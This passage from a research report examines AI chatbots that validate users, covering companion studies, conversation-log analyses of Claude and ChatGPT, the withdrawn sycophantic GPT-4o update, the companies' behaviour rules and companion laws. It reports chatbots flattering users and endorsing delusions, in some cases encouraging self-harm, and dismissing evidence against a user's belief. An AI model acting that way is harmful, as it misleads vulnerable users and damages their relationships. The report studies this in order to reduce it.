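If posts expressing loneliness rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.5% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be half a percentage point. Comparing the changes removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as Replika users always having been lonelier.

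Compared with all three groups, Replika users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression, stress and suicidal thoughts. The estimated difference for loneliness was roughly half a percentage point. A second analysis put the relative difference between 63% and 106%, which looks much larger because such posts are rare. Replika users also wrote more about relationships, though some of those posts may have been about their relationship with Replika.

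In the results table, the average loneliness in posts hardly changed among Replika users (a difference of 0.03) but fell in every comparison group (by 0.30 to 0.47). So the loneliness finding seems to come mostly from similar people becoming less lonely in their posts while Replika users stayed about the same.

Regression to the mean could produce this. The researchers matched Replika users with voice-assistant owners and film fans who had written unusually lonely posts. Many of those people may have been having a bad year and would have returned to normal anyway. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Regression to the mean also can't explain everything, because signs of suicidal thoughts rose somewhat among Replika users themselves.

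The software classified posts by their words and short phrases, and was about 90% accurate in tests. If 10 posts in 1,000 express loneliness and the software correctly classifies 90% of each kind, it will flag 9 of the lonely posts and 99 of the others. These errors would matter less if they affected every group equally, but joining a Replika forum changes what people write about. The researchers collected users' whole Reddit histories, apparently including posts in those forums. A post saying that Replika helped someone through a lonely winter could easily count as a sign of loneliness.

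Events in people's lives can also lead them to take up a companion. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, many of the 18 users interviewed had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a break-up. One had lost a partner and then chose a celebrity character who resembled her. If such a person writes more about grief in the following year, the loss is a more obvious cause than the chatbot. Difference-in-differences can't separate the companion's effect from that of an event that happens to only one group just as the "after" period begins.

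The researchers themselves say that their findings don't settle whether leaning on AI for emotional support is beneficial or harmful.

### Evidence of benefits

None of these long studies found a lasting overall gain in well-being. The more favourable results come from shorter studies or from studies that measured users only once. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a short three-survey study, found that students who felt supported by AI at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness.

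*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had few human ties. This finding comes from a single survey, and reverse causation can make a product look better or worse than it is. Cheerful and curious older people may be more likely to try a chatbot.

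AI might do more good by helping people talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something unrelated. Dana could use her assistant to prepare to ring Priya, instead of hearing from it every night that Priya was wrong.

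### No measure of values

None of these long studies measured users' moral, political or personal values, and well-being can't stand in for them.

A study of values would need to reach people before they started using a companion, or soon after, and give them the same values questionnaire at least three times. With only two surveys, researchers would again struggle to tell whether use or values changed first. The questions should also cover topics participants never discussed with the AI, such as how much patience Dana thinks her colleagues deserve.

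To find out what caused any change in users' values or beliefs, researchers would need a sample of the conversations, with consent, because hours of use would reveal little. They could then count how often the AI endorsed a user's claims, only accepted the user's feelings, or disagreed. They would also need a comparison group, because people's values can shift with age, work and politics whether or not they talk to an AI. Ideally, they would randomly assign willing users to an agreeing or a neutral version for the year.

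Such a study would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the Character.AI study, it would have to start with about 4,200 in each group. Adjusting for people's values at the start would reduce those numbers, and so would recruiting people who are easier to find again a year later.

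## Evidence from records of real conversations

Companies that run AI systems keep records of conversations between users and AI assistants. These logs capture ordinary use, in which users choose the chatbot and topic themselves. To protect users' privacy, researchers usually analyze the conversations with an AI model instead of reading them, so most of the findings depend on how accurately one model can assess another's conversations.

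### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

The log study most relevant to values, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 1.5 million conversations between Claude and members of the public from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could mislead a user. Claude could distort Dana's beliefs by confirming that Priya invented an excuse. It could distort her value judgements by telling her that self-respect matters more than loyalty, if she doesn't really think so. It could distort her actions by writing an angry message that doesn't reflect what she cares about, which she then sends unchanged.

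A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. They compare this potential to that of a doctor, who could easily mislead patients because they depend on the doctor's knowledge, whether or not the doctor actually does.

For value judgements, the potential for harm is rated mild if the user occasionally asks what Claude thinks is right, moderate if the user asks regularly, and severe if the user systematically relies on Claude's moral judgement. Because the rating depends on this reliance, a high rating doesn't show that anyone's values changed or that Claude's advice was bad. Someone with a violent partner might repeatedly ask whether the behaviour is acceptable, and might need to hear a firm "no".

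### How software rated the conversations

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations unrelated to these risks, such as most coding requests. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and described what happened in each. Software then grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group. The researchers read these summaries. The quotations in them are illustrative rather than word for word.

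On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones. The small model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations that should have been rated moderate or severe for some risk. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

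The table gives the rates from Anthropic's summary of the paper.

| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 2% of conversations carried some risk to the user's value judgements, and roughly a quarter of those were moderate or severe. The severe rates are the least certain because severe cases are so rare that a small error rate can greatly change the count. If the software wrongly flagged 1 in 4,000 harmless conversations as severe, these errors would make up about half of the reported severe cases for value judgements.

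Risk was much more common when people talked about relationships and lifestyle. Sharma and colleagues report that about 8% of those conversations had a moderate or severe rating in at least one of the three categories, while a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

### What users asked for

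When value judgements were at moderate or severe risk, Claude was most often judging the character of someone, typically a person in the user's life, with labels such as "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely disputed them. The risk usually stayed at about the same level throughout the conversation, as users asked for further judgements about the same situation.

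When users' beliefs were at risk, the risk more often grew. Claude confirmed a suspicion, the user built on it, and Claude confirmed the larger version too, much as in the models of spiralling belief. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Claude seldom invented facts, and more often agreed too readily or sounded certain about things that nobody in the conversation could know, such as why Priya cancelled.

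Both kinds of risk were more common when users seemed attached to Claude, dependent on it or in distress, or treated it as an authority. Severe attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations. However, the same model rated attachment and risk from the same text, so an emotional conversation could have scored high on both.

### Signs of actual harm

Users sometimes reveal in the conversation that harm has occurred. The software found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a distorted action in 0.018%. Some users who had come to believe in conspiracies ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most expressed no regret.

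In about 50 of the cases involving actions, users had sent messages that Claude had written or coached them through, usually to a romantic interest, a relative or a former partner. Many came back and said they regretted sending them. The summary includes remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some messages had worsened a quarrel or led the other person to block the user.

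These cases are some of the best evidence that an AI can lead people to act in ways they later disown. But people who received a warm reply had less reason to come back and complain. People also regret messages they wrote without help, as Dana may, and the logs don't show what these users would have sent without the AI's help.

The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements in the 1.5 million conversations. This is very weak evidence that none occurred, because the software could detect a distortion only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation.

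### Higher approval, and a rise during 2025

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down, which also shares it with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues rated the potential for harm in more than 500,000 of these conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

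Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, but it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, as one would expect if they didn't know they had been misled.

Few people rate their conversations, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a different reply. But the pattern fits the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which people randomly assigned to an affirming chatbot rated its replies higher.

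The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change the share of harmful ones.

Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, especially from around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Personal topics became more common, but this can't fully explain the rise because the share also rose within those topics. The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, which a new model alone wouldn't explain.

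Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have made fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people sent in complaints about them and personal conversations made up a larger share of the feedback. In that case the rate could have risen without any change in how Claude treated people who confided in it. The researchers couldn't check whether the rate also rose in unrated conversations, because Anthropic deletes those sooner.

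### Support and companionship on Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers a wider range of personal conversations, most of them probably harmless. Software searched about 4.5 million conversations and picked out 131,484 (2.9%) in which people sought things like relationship advice, coaching, counselling or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

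Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when someone wanted dangerous weight-loss advice. Pushback included refusing a request and challenging something the user had said. The low rate doesn't by itself show flattery, because someone who wants help preparing for a job interview may say nothing that needs challenging.

Anthropic measured sycophancy more directly in its 2026 study of personal guidance. Its software detected sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't. Users also pushed back more often about relationships (21% of conversations) than about other subjects (15% on average).

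The 2025 study also used software to rate the mood of users' messages from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1), and compared the last three messages in a conversation with the first three. On average, people sounded slightly more positive by the end. Anthropic found this reassuring because it saw no clear sign of conversations growing steadily more negative.

However, people tend to begin with the problem and may end by saying thank you, and Anthropic acknowledges that this pattern could affect the result. Agreement from Claude could also produce the improvement. If Claude told Dana that she had done nothing wrong, she would probably sound happier, whether or not it was true. The study excluded delusions and extreme use from its analysis and did not measure what users believed or valued.

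### A small group of emotional users on ChatGPT

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found that a small group of users had far more emotional conversations than the average user. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affectionate language or dependence on ChatGPT.

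The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. It compared randomly chosen users of this feature with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Emotional cues were generally more common among power users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these cues.

In an earlier comparison of about 400,000 conversations, most of the signs appeared three to ten times as often in spoken conversations as in typed ones. People chose whether to speak or type, and those who wanted company may have preferred a voice, so the difference doesn't show that speaking aloud makes people more emotional. In the same project's trial, by Fang and colleagues, being assigned a voice made very little difference to loneliness.

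Phang and colleagues also received 4,076 survey responses. Only a minority in either group thought of ChatGPT as a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to, and slightly more likely to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them. The survey could have missed some of the most attached users, because people chose whether to answer and it appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. Neither the survey nor the software measured changes in people's values.

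### Logs from people with delusional beliefs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had gone badly wrong. They recruited participants through a survey advertised online and by word of mouth, referrals from journalists, and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally.

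The researchers kept only logs with signs of delusional thinking. One user came to believe they had found a way to see into the future and decided to tell space agencies, and the chatbot flattered the user for it. Another started by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

Two people supplied almost half of the messages, so averages that weight each participant equally are the fairest measure. By that measure, in 65% of their messages the chatbots encouraged users or endorsed their views, and in 29% they endorsed a delusional belief. Users expressed such beliefs in about 16% of their own messages.

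Software produced these figures too, and the researchers checked small samples by hand. They agreed with the software on 15 of 18 messages it had marked as affirming the user and 9 of 12 it had marked as endorsing a delusion. They agreed on only 4 of 13 it had marked as giving the user or their ideas grand importance, so the reported rate of 37.5% for that behaviour is probably much too high.

The paper's overall rate of sycophancy, given as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another, is less useful because it includes messages that simply summarise what the user said. The trained listeners in the experiments by Itzchakov and colleagues also summarised what they heard.

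The chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as the users did, but this difference alone does not show that the chatbots led the users into them. A user can state a belief once and then ask questions about it, while the chatbot affirms it in every answer. Mehta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the same logs and found evidence of influence in both directions.

In one case, a user believed that a chatbot was conscious. When the user showed it articles and comments from people they knew that contradicted this belief, the chatbot dismissed the articles and comments. Similarly, if Dana repeated a mutual friend's defence of Priya to her assistant, the assistant could explain it away.

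The logs also show why accepting a feeling should be distinguished from endorsing a plan. Users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves in 69 messages. Within the next few messages, the chatbots acknowledged their pain in 66% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed them to help in 56%. In about 10%, they encouraged or enabled self-harm.

Moore and colleagues had no comparison group, such as equally heavy users who never became deluded. Chatbots may have been just as affirming to those users. They also had no diagnoses. In 15 of the 19 logs, the software flagged at least five messages as mentioning the user's own mental health condition, although human reviewers confirmed only 6 of the 10 flags they checked. Many participants may have been vulnerable before they started using the chatbots.

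About four fifths of the messages from identifiable models came from GPT-4o, whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew, so the study provides weaker evidence about newer systems. GPT-5 was also sycophantic and endorsed delusions in these logs, but there was too little data to compare the two models.

### Building a false belief together

Lucy Osler of the University of Exeter offers a way to think about such cases in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), published in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026. People often say that an AI "hallucinates" when it produces false information. Osler argues that users can also hallucinate with an AI, by developing a false belief together with it.

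Osler draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can be spread across a person and the things they use. Someone who relies on a diary, for instance, does part of their remembering with it. The University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us* highlights what Osler calls the "dual function" of conversational AI, which serves as both a tool for thinking and an apparent partner in conversation. It can therefore store a false belief, as a diary can, but unlike a diary it can also affirm the belief and add to it.

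One of Moore and colleagues' participants fits this description well. The user asked the chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot told the user that this had created a kind of consciousness. Part of the belief was stored in the message and so carried over to the next conversation.

A sceptic could say that a flattering source misled a trusting person, without claiming that the two share a belief. The difference between these descriptions matters most when someone tries to correct the mistake. If Dana learned that Priya's father had been ill, she might forgive Priya, but an assistant with a saved note that Priya was unreliable could revive the complaint a month later. Osler's argument explains how that could happen, but not how often it does.

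### Political views in conversation

*AI Pandering* (2026) audits whether chatbots tell people different things depending on their politics. AI systems played users with a range of political views and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, so the chatbots had to infer it from what they said.

The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views. Varying the confidence goes further than ordinary tact, because how certain a fact about vaccine safety is doesn't depend on who asks.

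Simulated users may reveal their politics more clearly than real people do, so the researchers also tested whether chatbots adopt users' framing in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. This test addresses whether the behaviour occurs outside the audit, but not whether it changes anyone's opinion, because simulated users have no opinions to change and the people in WildChat did not rate theirs before and after their conversations.

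### What the logs leave out

Conversation logs don't record what users believed before their first message. Someone who tells Claude that the neighbours are watching them may have believed it for years or begun to suspect it that morning. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether the same person had seemed less certain a month earlier. Moore and colleagues had logs covering up to almost three years, but these also lack a record of users' earlier beliefs.

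Logs also leave out most of what happens between messages. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, such as from friends, family or professionals. Others may have done so without mentioning it. If Dana returned to her assistant much calmer, a researcher reading the log couldn't tell whether the assistant's advice had helped or Priya had phoned to apologise.

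Logs also rarely show what people do after their last message. Dana might follow the advice, forget it or decide it was ridiculous, and the log would look the same. Anthropic says that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead, and suggests interviewing users after they receive guidance. Interviews could establish whether Dana sent a second message and how Priya responded, but Dana might not be able to tell whether her idea of loyalty had changed.

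## What developers' rules and companion laws say about flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, but was withdrawing it by the following Monday. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company published two explanations within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI admits in its second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A user like Dana might have got praise for the first angry message and help with a second.

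### What went wrong with GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its models on several scores at once, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the reply, so the result depends on how much weight each one carries. With only two scores, the total might be

total = (1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × user-feedback score,

where *w* is the weight on user feedback. Suppose a candid reply to Dana gets a main score of 0.7 and a feedback score of 0.4, while a flattering reply gets 0.5 and 0.8. If *w* is 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.64 to 0.56. If *w* is 0.4, the flattering one wins by 0.62 to 0.58. The winner changes when *w* passes one third, although nobody has decided to reward flattery.

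These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes something similar. Its April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Other changes involved memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary score, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model with one change removed at a time. User feedback is a plausible cause of the flattery, but nobody outside the company can tell how much it contributed.

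In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help with exaggerated friendliness, since Kirk and colleagues found that it was less appealing after a month than on the first day. But it might not help with agreement, because people in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial felt more understood by the agreeing AI as the weeks passed.

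Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. The company launched the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they would not have applied to Dana.

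The trial with users was unlikely to reveal flattery as a problem because it measured approval and use. People tend to approve of replies that take their side, so a more flattering model could easily look better.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when users liked the model. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and promised to announce even subtle changes. The commitment to block releases that users like is the most important, because the failure was in the decision to release. OpenAI also offered users a choice of default personalities, but this may do less good, since most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' last study chose the AI that agreed with them.

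### Users who missed GPT-4o

The withdrawal restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, and some users became very fond of the model. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought it back for paying users within days. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Developers could still build it into their own products.

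The protests show that some people valued GPT-4o's manner, but not which part of it. Warmth, flattery, a familiar writing style and a dislike of sudden change could all have produced the same complaints. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of the conversations rose even among people whose AI was cold and formal, so missing a model is poor evidence that it flattered its users. The protesters were also defending the model in general, not the update OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

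OpenAI has continued to adjust how its models talk. In January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default. Then in February, three days before it retired GPT-4o, it made GPT-5.2 Instant's tone more measured. Users can also choose how warm ChatGPT sounds.

### Two kinds of rulebook

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic wrote *Claude’s Constitution* primarily for Claude, and it describes the character the company hopes the model will have, in words such as "virtue" and "wisdom". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) reads more like a rulebook. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI wrote the spec mainly for people, so that employees, users and policymakers can debate what the models should do.

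In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) tell Claude not to flatter people or be sycophantic, and present this as part of caring about someone. Amanda Askell made the same point in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), saying it is fine "to say something that's hard to hear" as long as it isn't harsh or mean.

OpenAI wants its assistant to be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". If a user gives an opinion along with a question, the assistant may empathise with why the user might think so, but should not change its position just to agree. This is close to the distinction between accepting feelings and endorsing claims. An October 2025 update added examples of users who are in distress or losing touch with reality, in which the assistant acknowledges their feelings without reinforcing false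 or harmful beliefs.

The worked examples in OpenAI's section on sycophancy are less helpful for someone like Dana. They cover a definition of the electoral college, a haiku about fast food and a question about which president the assistant prefers. In each case the assistant can see what it has to judge. With a quarrel, it sees only one person's account, and it could follow the rule against changing its position while accepting Dana's story from the start. OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, which at least concerns this kind of mistake.

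### Who can switch the rule off

The documents differ most clearly in what happens if a user asks for flattery. OpenAI gives every rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule, not even OpenAI through its own instructions to the model. A "user" rule is a default that a user or developer can override, but only explicitly. The lowest level, "guideline", covers things like swearing, and the assistant can depart from these rules if it infers from context that the user wants something different.

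The Model Spec's rules against sycophancy and lying are both user-level defaults. It appears to let the assistant comply if Dana writes, "Don't be balanced tonight, just take my side", but not if she merely sounds upset. OpenAI says such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", which would rule out the gradual slide into agreement that Sharma and colleagues found in some of Claude's conversations.

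The developer of a companion app has the same power, and users may not know the developer has used it. In ChatGPT, by contrast, OpenAI commits not to let personalisation override any rule ranked above a guideline, so choosing a warmer personality shouldn't lead ChatGPT to flatter the user. OpenAI encourages other developers to do the same but doesn't require it.

Anthropic gives users less control on this point. They can ask Claude for blunter feedback, but the constitution treats honesty as nearly an absolute rule and excludes even white lies. Claude could comfort Dana or help her make the strongest case for her side, but it should not sincerely tell her she was right if it has no reason to think so.

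OpenAI also disallows white lies by default. In one of its examples, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The assistant breaks the rule if it says it is sure she will. By the same reasoning, an assistant shouldn't promise Dana that Priya will write back.

Both companies also try to prevent statements that are true but misleading. Anthropic tells Claude not to create false impressions through selective framing, and OpenAI treats it as lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. These rules matter because Chandra and colleagues found that a bot could mislead users with carefully chosen facts. But the rules are hard to apply to a private quarrel. If Dana never mentioned Priya's offer to reschedule, the assistant doesn't know about it and can at most ask what else happened.

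### Reliance, engagement and a user's own values

OpenAI is stricter about relationships than about flattery. In October 2025 it added a rule, "Respect real-world ties", which forbids its models from having any relationship with a user that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human ones. This is a root rule, so developers could not switch it off as they could the rule against flattery.

OpenAI's examples mostly concern what the assistant says. It can tell a lonely user that it is there to talk, but it breaks the rule if it says that it wishes it could hold them, that they are special and that it is always there for them. In Kim and colleagues' study, the "relational" chatbot, which most of the young adolescents preferred, also told the student that it would always be there to listen. OpenAI might not object to that sentence alone, but the overlap shows that the rule comes close to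 prohibiting a style that children like.

An assistant could avoid all of this language and still have the effect OpenAI wants to prevent. The agreeing AI in the three-week trial used the same tone as the neutral one, yet people who talked to it ended up slightly less satisfied with their human contact. Nobody could detect that from a single reply, so OpenAI would have to follow users for weeks to find out whether a model complies with the rule's main sentence.

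Anthropic relies more on judgement. Under its constitution for Claude, it matters whether people would endorse their reliance on Claude if they thought about it. Claude can give emotional support while encouraging people to have other sources of it. A housebound person could talk to Claude every day, if they would be glad of it when they thought it over. But Claude has to guess what someone would think on reflection, often from a single conversation.

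Anthropic tells Claude not to try to maximise how much people use it or depend on it. OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI a good deal of discretion. Dana might spend an hour a night talking about the Priya affair, feel better every time and give each conversation a thumbs up, and OpenAI would still have to decide whether the time had benefited her.

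On users' own values, OpenAI holds that an assistant should help humanity and not shape it. On most moral questions, its models should give relevant context without taking a stance, though they should say plainly that slavery or genocide is wrong. If a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, answering yes breaks the rule. OpenAI recommends replying that only the user can decide and asking when their feelings began to change.

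This would prevent many of the verdicts Sharma and colleagues found Claude giving when users asked whether someone in their life was toxic. People may still infer a verdict, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have a weak preference for kindness, truth and personal growth unless there is evidence otherwise. Anthropic goes further and wants Claude to care about people's long-term interests, while respecting their right to make their own decisions. Askell described this balance to Axios as "people looking out for us without being paternalistic". If Dana has decided to end the friendship, an assistant following either company's document should respect that, but one following Anthropic's has more reason to mention that she may regret it.

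In December 2025 OpenAI added stricter principles for users aged 13 to 17, which call for extra care with romantic role-play and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The August 2026 update added detail about how the assistant should relate to teenagers.

### Do the models follow the rules?

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o, so a written rule isn't enough to prevent it. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that Claude's replies may not always match the document's ideals.

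Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested how well six OpenAI models followed the Model Spec. They wrote 596 short conversations covering 225 of its provisions. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, and they counted a 6 or 7 as compliance.

| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
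| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is encouraging, and Guo and Wolfe think most of it is real, although the older models were trained on earlier versions of the rules. The top-scoring model was also the grader, so its score is somewhat suspect. The later models have not clearly improved on GPT-5 Thinking.

These figures are weak evidence about flattery in particular, because they cover everything in the Model Spec that applies to text, from following instructions to writing style, with fewer than three conversations per provision on average. The conversations are short and simple, whereas the worst cases in Moore and colleagues' logs developed over thousands of messages. OpenAI has also released newer models since, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

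Anthropic's figures are more relevant, because they come from real requests for personal guidance. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's description of its test. The software checked whether Claude would push back, keep its position when challenged, praise ideas only as much as they deserved and speak frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. If the software is roughly right, Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, so it breaks Anthropic's rule on flattery fairly often in the kind of conversation Dana is having.

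Claude's 25% and GPT-5.4 Thinking's 13% failure rate don't show that Claude flatters more, because the companies measured different things. Anthropic counted one kind of failure in real conversations on a difficult subject, while OpenAI counted every kind in invented conversations. A fair comparison would give both models the same quarrels, told from both sides, and have someone outside the two companies grade the answers.

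According to its release notes, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of replies. OpenAI presented this as an improvement in tone, but a teaser also invites users to send another message whether or not they need to. The model had apparently learned to write in a way that fits badly with the commitment on time-on-site.

### What companion laws require

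Neither document binds Google, Meta, xAI, Character.AI or the many smaller companies that sell companions. Laws can bind them. The first American laws on AI companions took effect in New York on 5 November 2025 and in California, as SB 243, on 1 January 2026.

Both states require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. New York operators must also tell users at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, that they are not talking to a human, and repeat this at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California requires such a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. When California operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and must take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or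 encouraging sexual conduct.

Neither law limits flattery or stops a company from encouraging adults to depend on its product. An assistant could remind Dana every three hours that it is a machine and still tell her between reminders that she was right about Priya. The reminders probably wouldn't make her discount the praise much, since Cheng and colleagues found that labelling a reply as AI did not significantly change its effect on people's judgements.

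An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. Even the earlier version didn't address chatbots' tendency to agree with users, although a company that could no longer profit from longer conversations would have had one less reason to flatter them.

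Neither law clearly covers Dana's assistant. New York's definition describes a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters, so a general assistant with its memory switched off might not qualify. California's definition is broader. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Most people who confide in AI use general assistants, so how widely the laws apply depends largely on how courts read these definitions.

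New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations, while in California, people harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But a user who lost a friendship after bad advice from a flattering chatbot would have no claim under SB 243 if the operator had given the required notices and followed its crisis procedure.

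The draft rules on human-like interactive AI that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 came much closer to limiting emotional dependence. They would have barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them addicted. Providers would also have had to assess users' emotions and dependence, step in when someone showed signs of addiction, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. A final text could differ, so the draft is better evidence of what the regulator wanted than of what Chinese companies must do.

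Under a rule like that, constant agreement could become a legal problem if the regulator thought a company was using it to make people dependent. The rule would be hard to enforce. An inspector can easily check whether a reminder appears after two hours, but would need internal documents or long studies of users to show that a company had designed its companion to replace friends. The duty to assess dependence also has a drawback, because the provider would have to monitor the emotions of people who may have turned to an AI to avoid being watched or judged.

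## Arguments for and against limits on validation

Tom tells an assistant that he has cut off his sister Ruth. At their father's seventieth birthday party, she thanked everyone who had helped except him, although he had done most of the cooking. He has blocked her number and wants support. The assistant could reply in at least four ways.

| Type of reply | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Endorsing | "You did the right thing. Someone who treats you like that doesn't deserve a place in your life." |
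| Accepting | "That sounds really painful, especially after all the work you put in." |
| Questioning | "Have you talked to her about it? How were things between you before the party?" |
| Disagreeing | "I think blocking her goes too far. She may just have forgotten, so I'd ask her first." |

The endorsing and accepting replies are both pure validation because they only affirm. A strict limit on pure validation would stop the assistant from telling Tom only that the evening sounds painful, even though almost all the evidence of harm concerns endorsement.

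### What each reply would probably do

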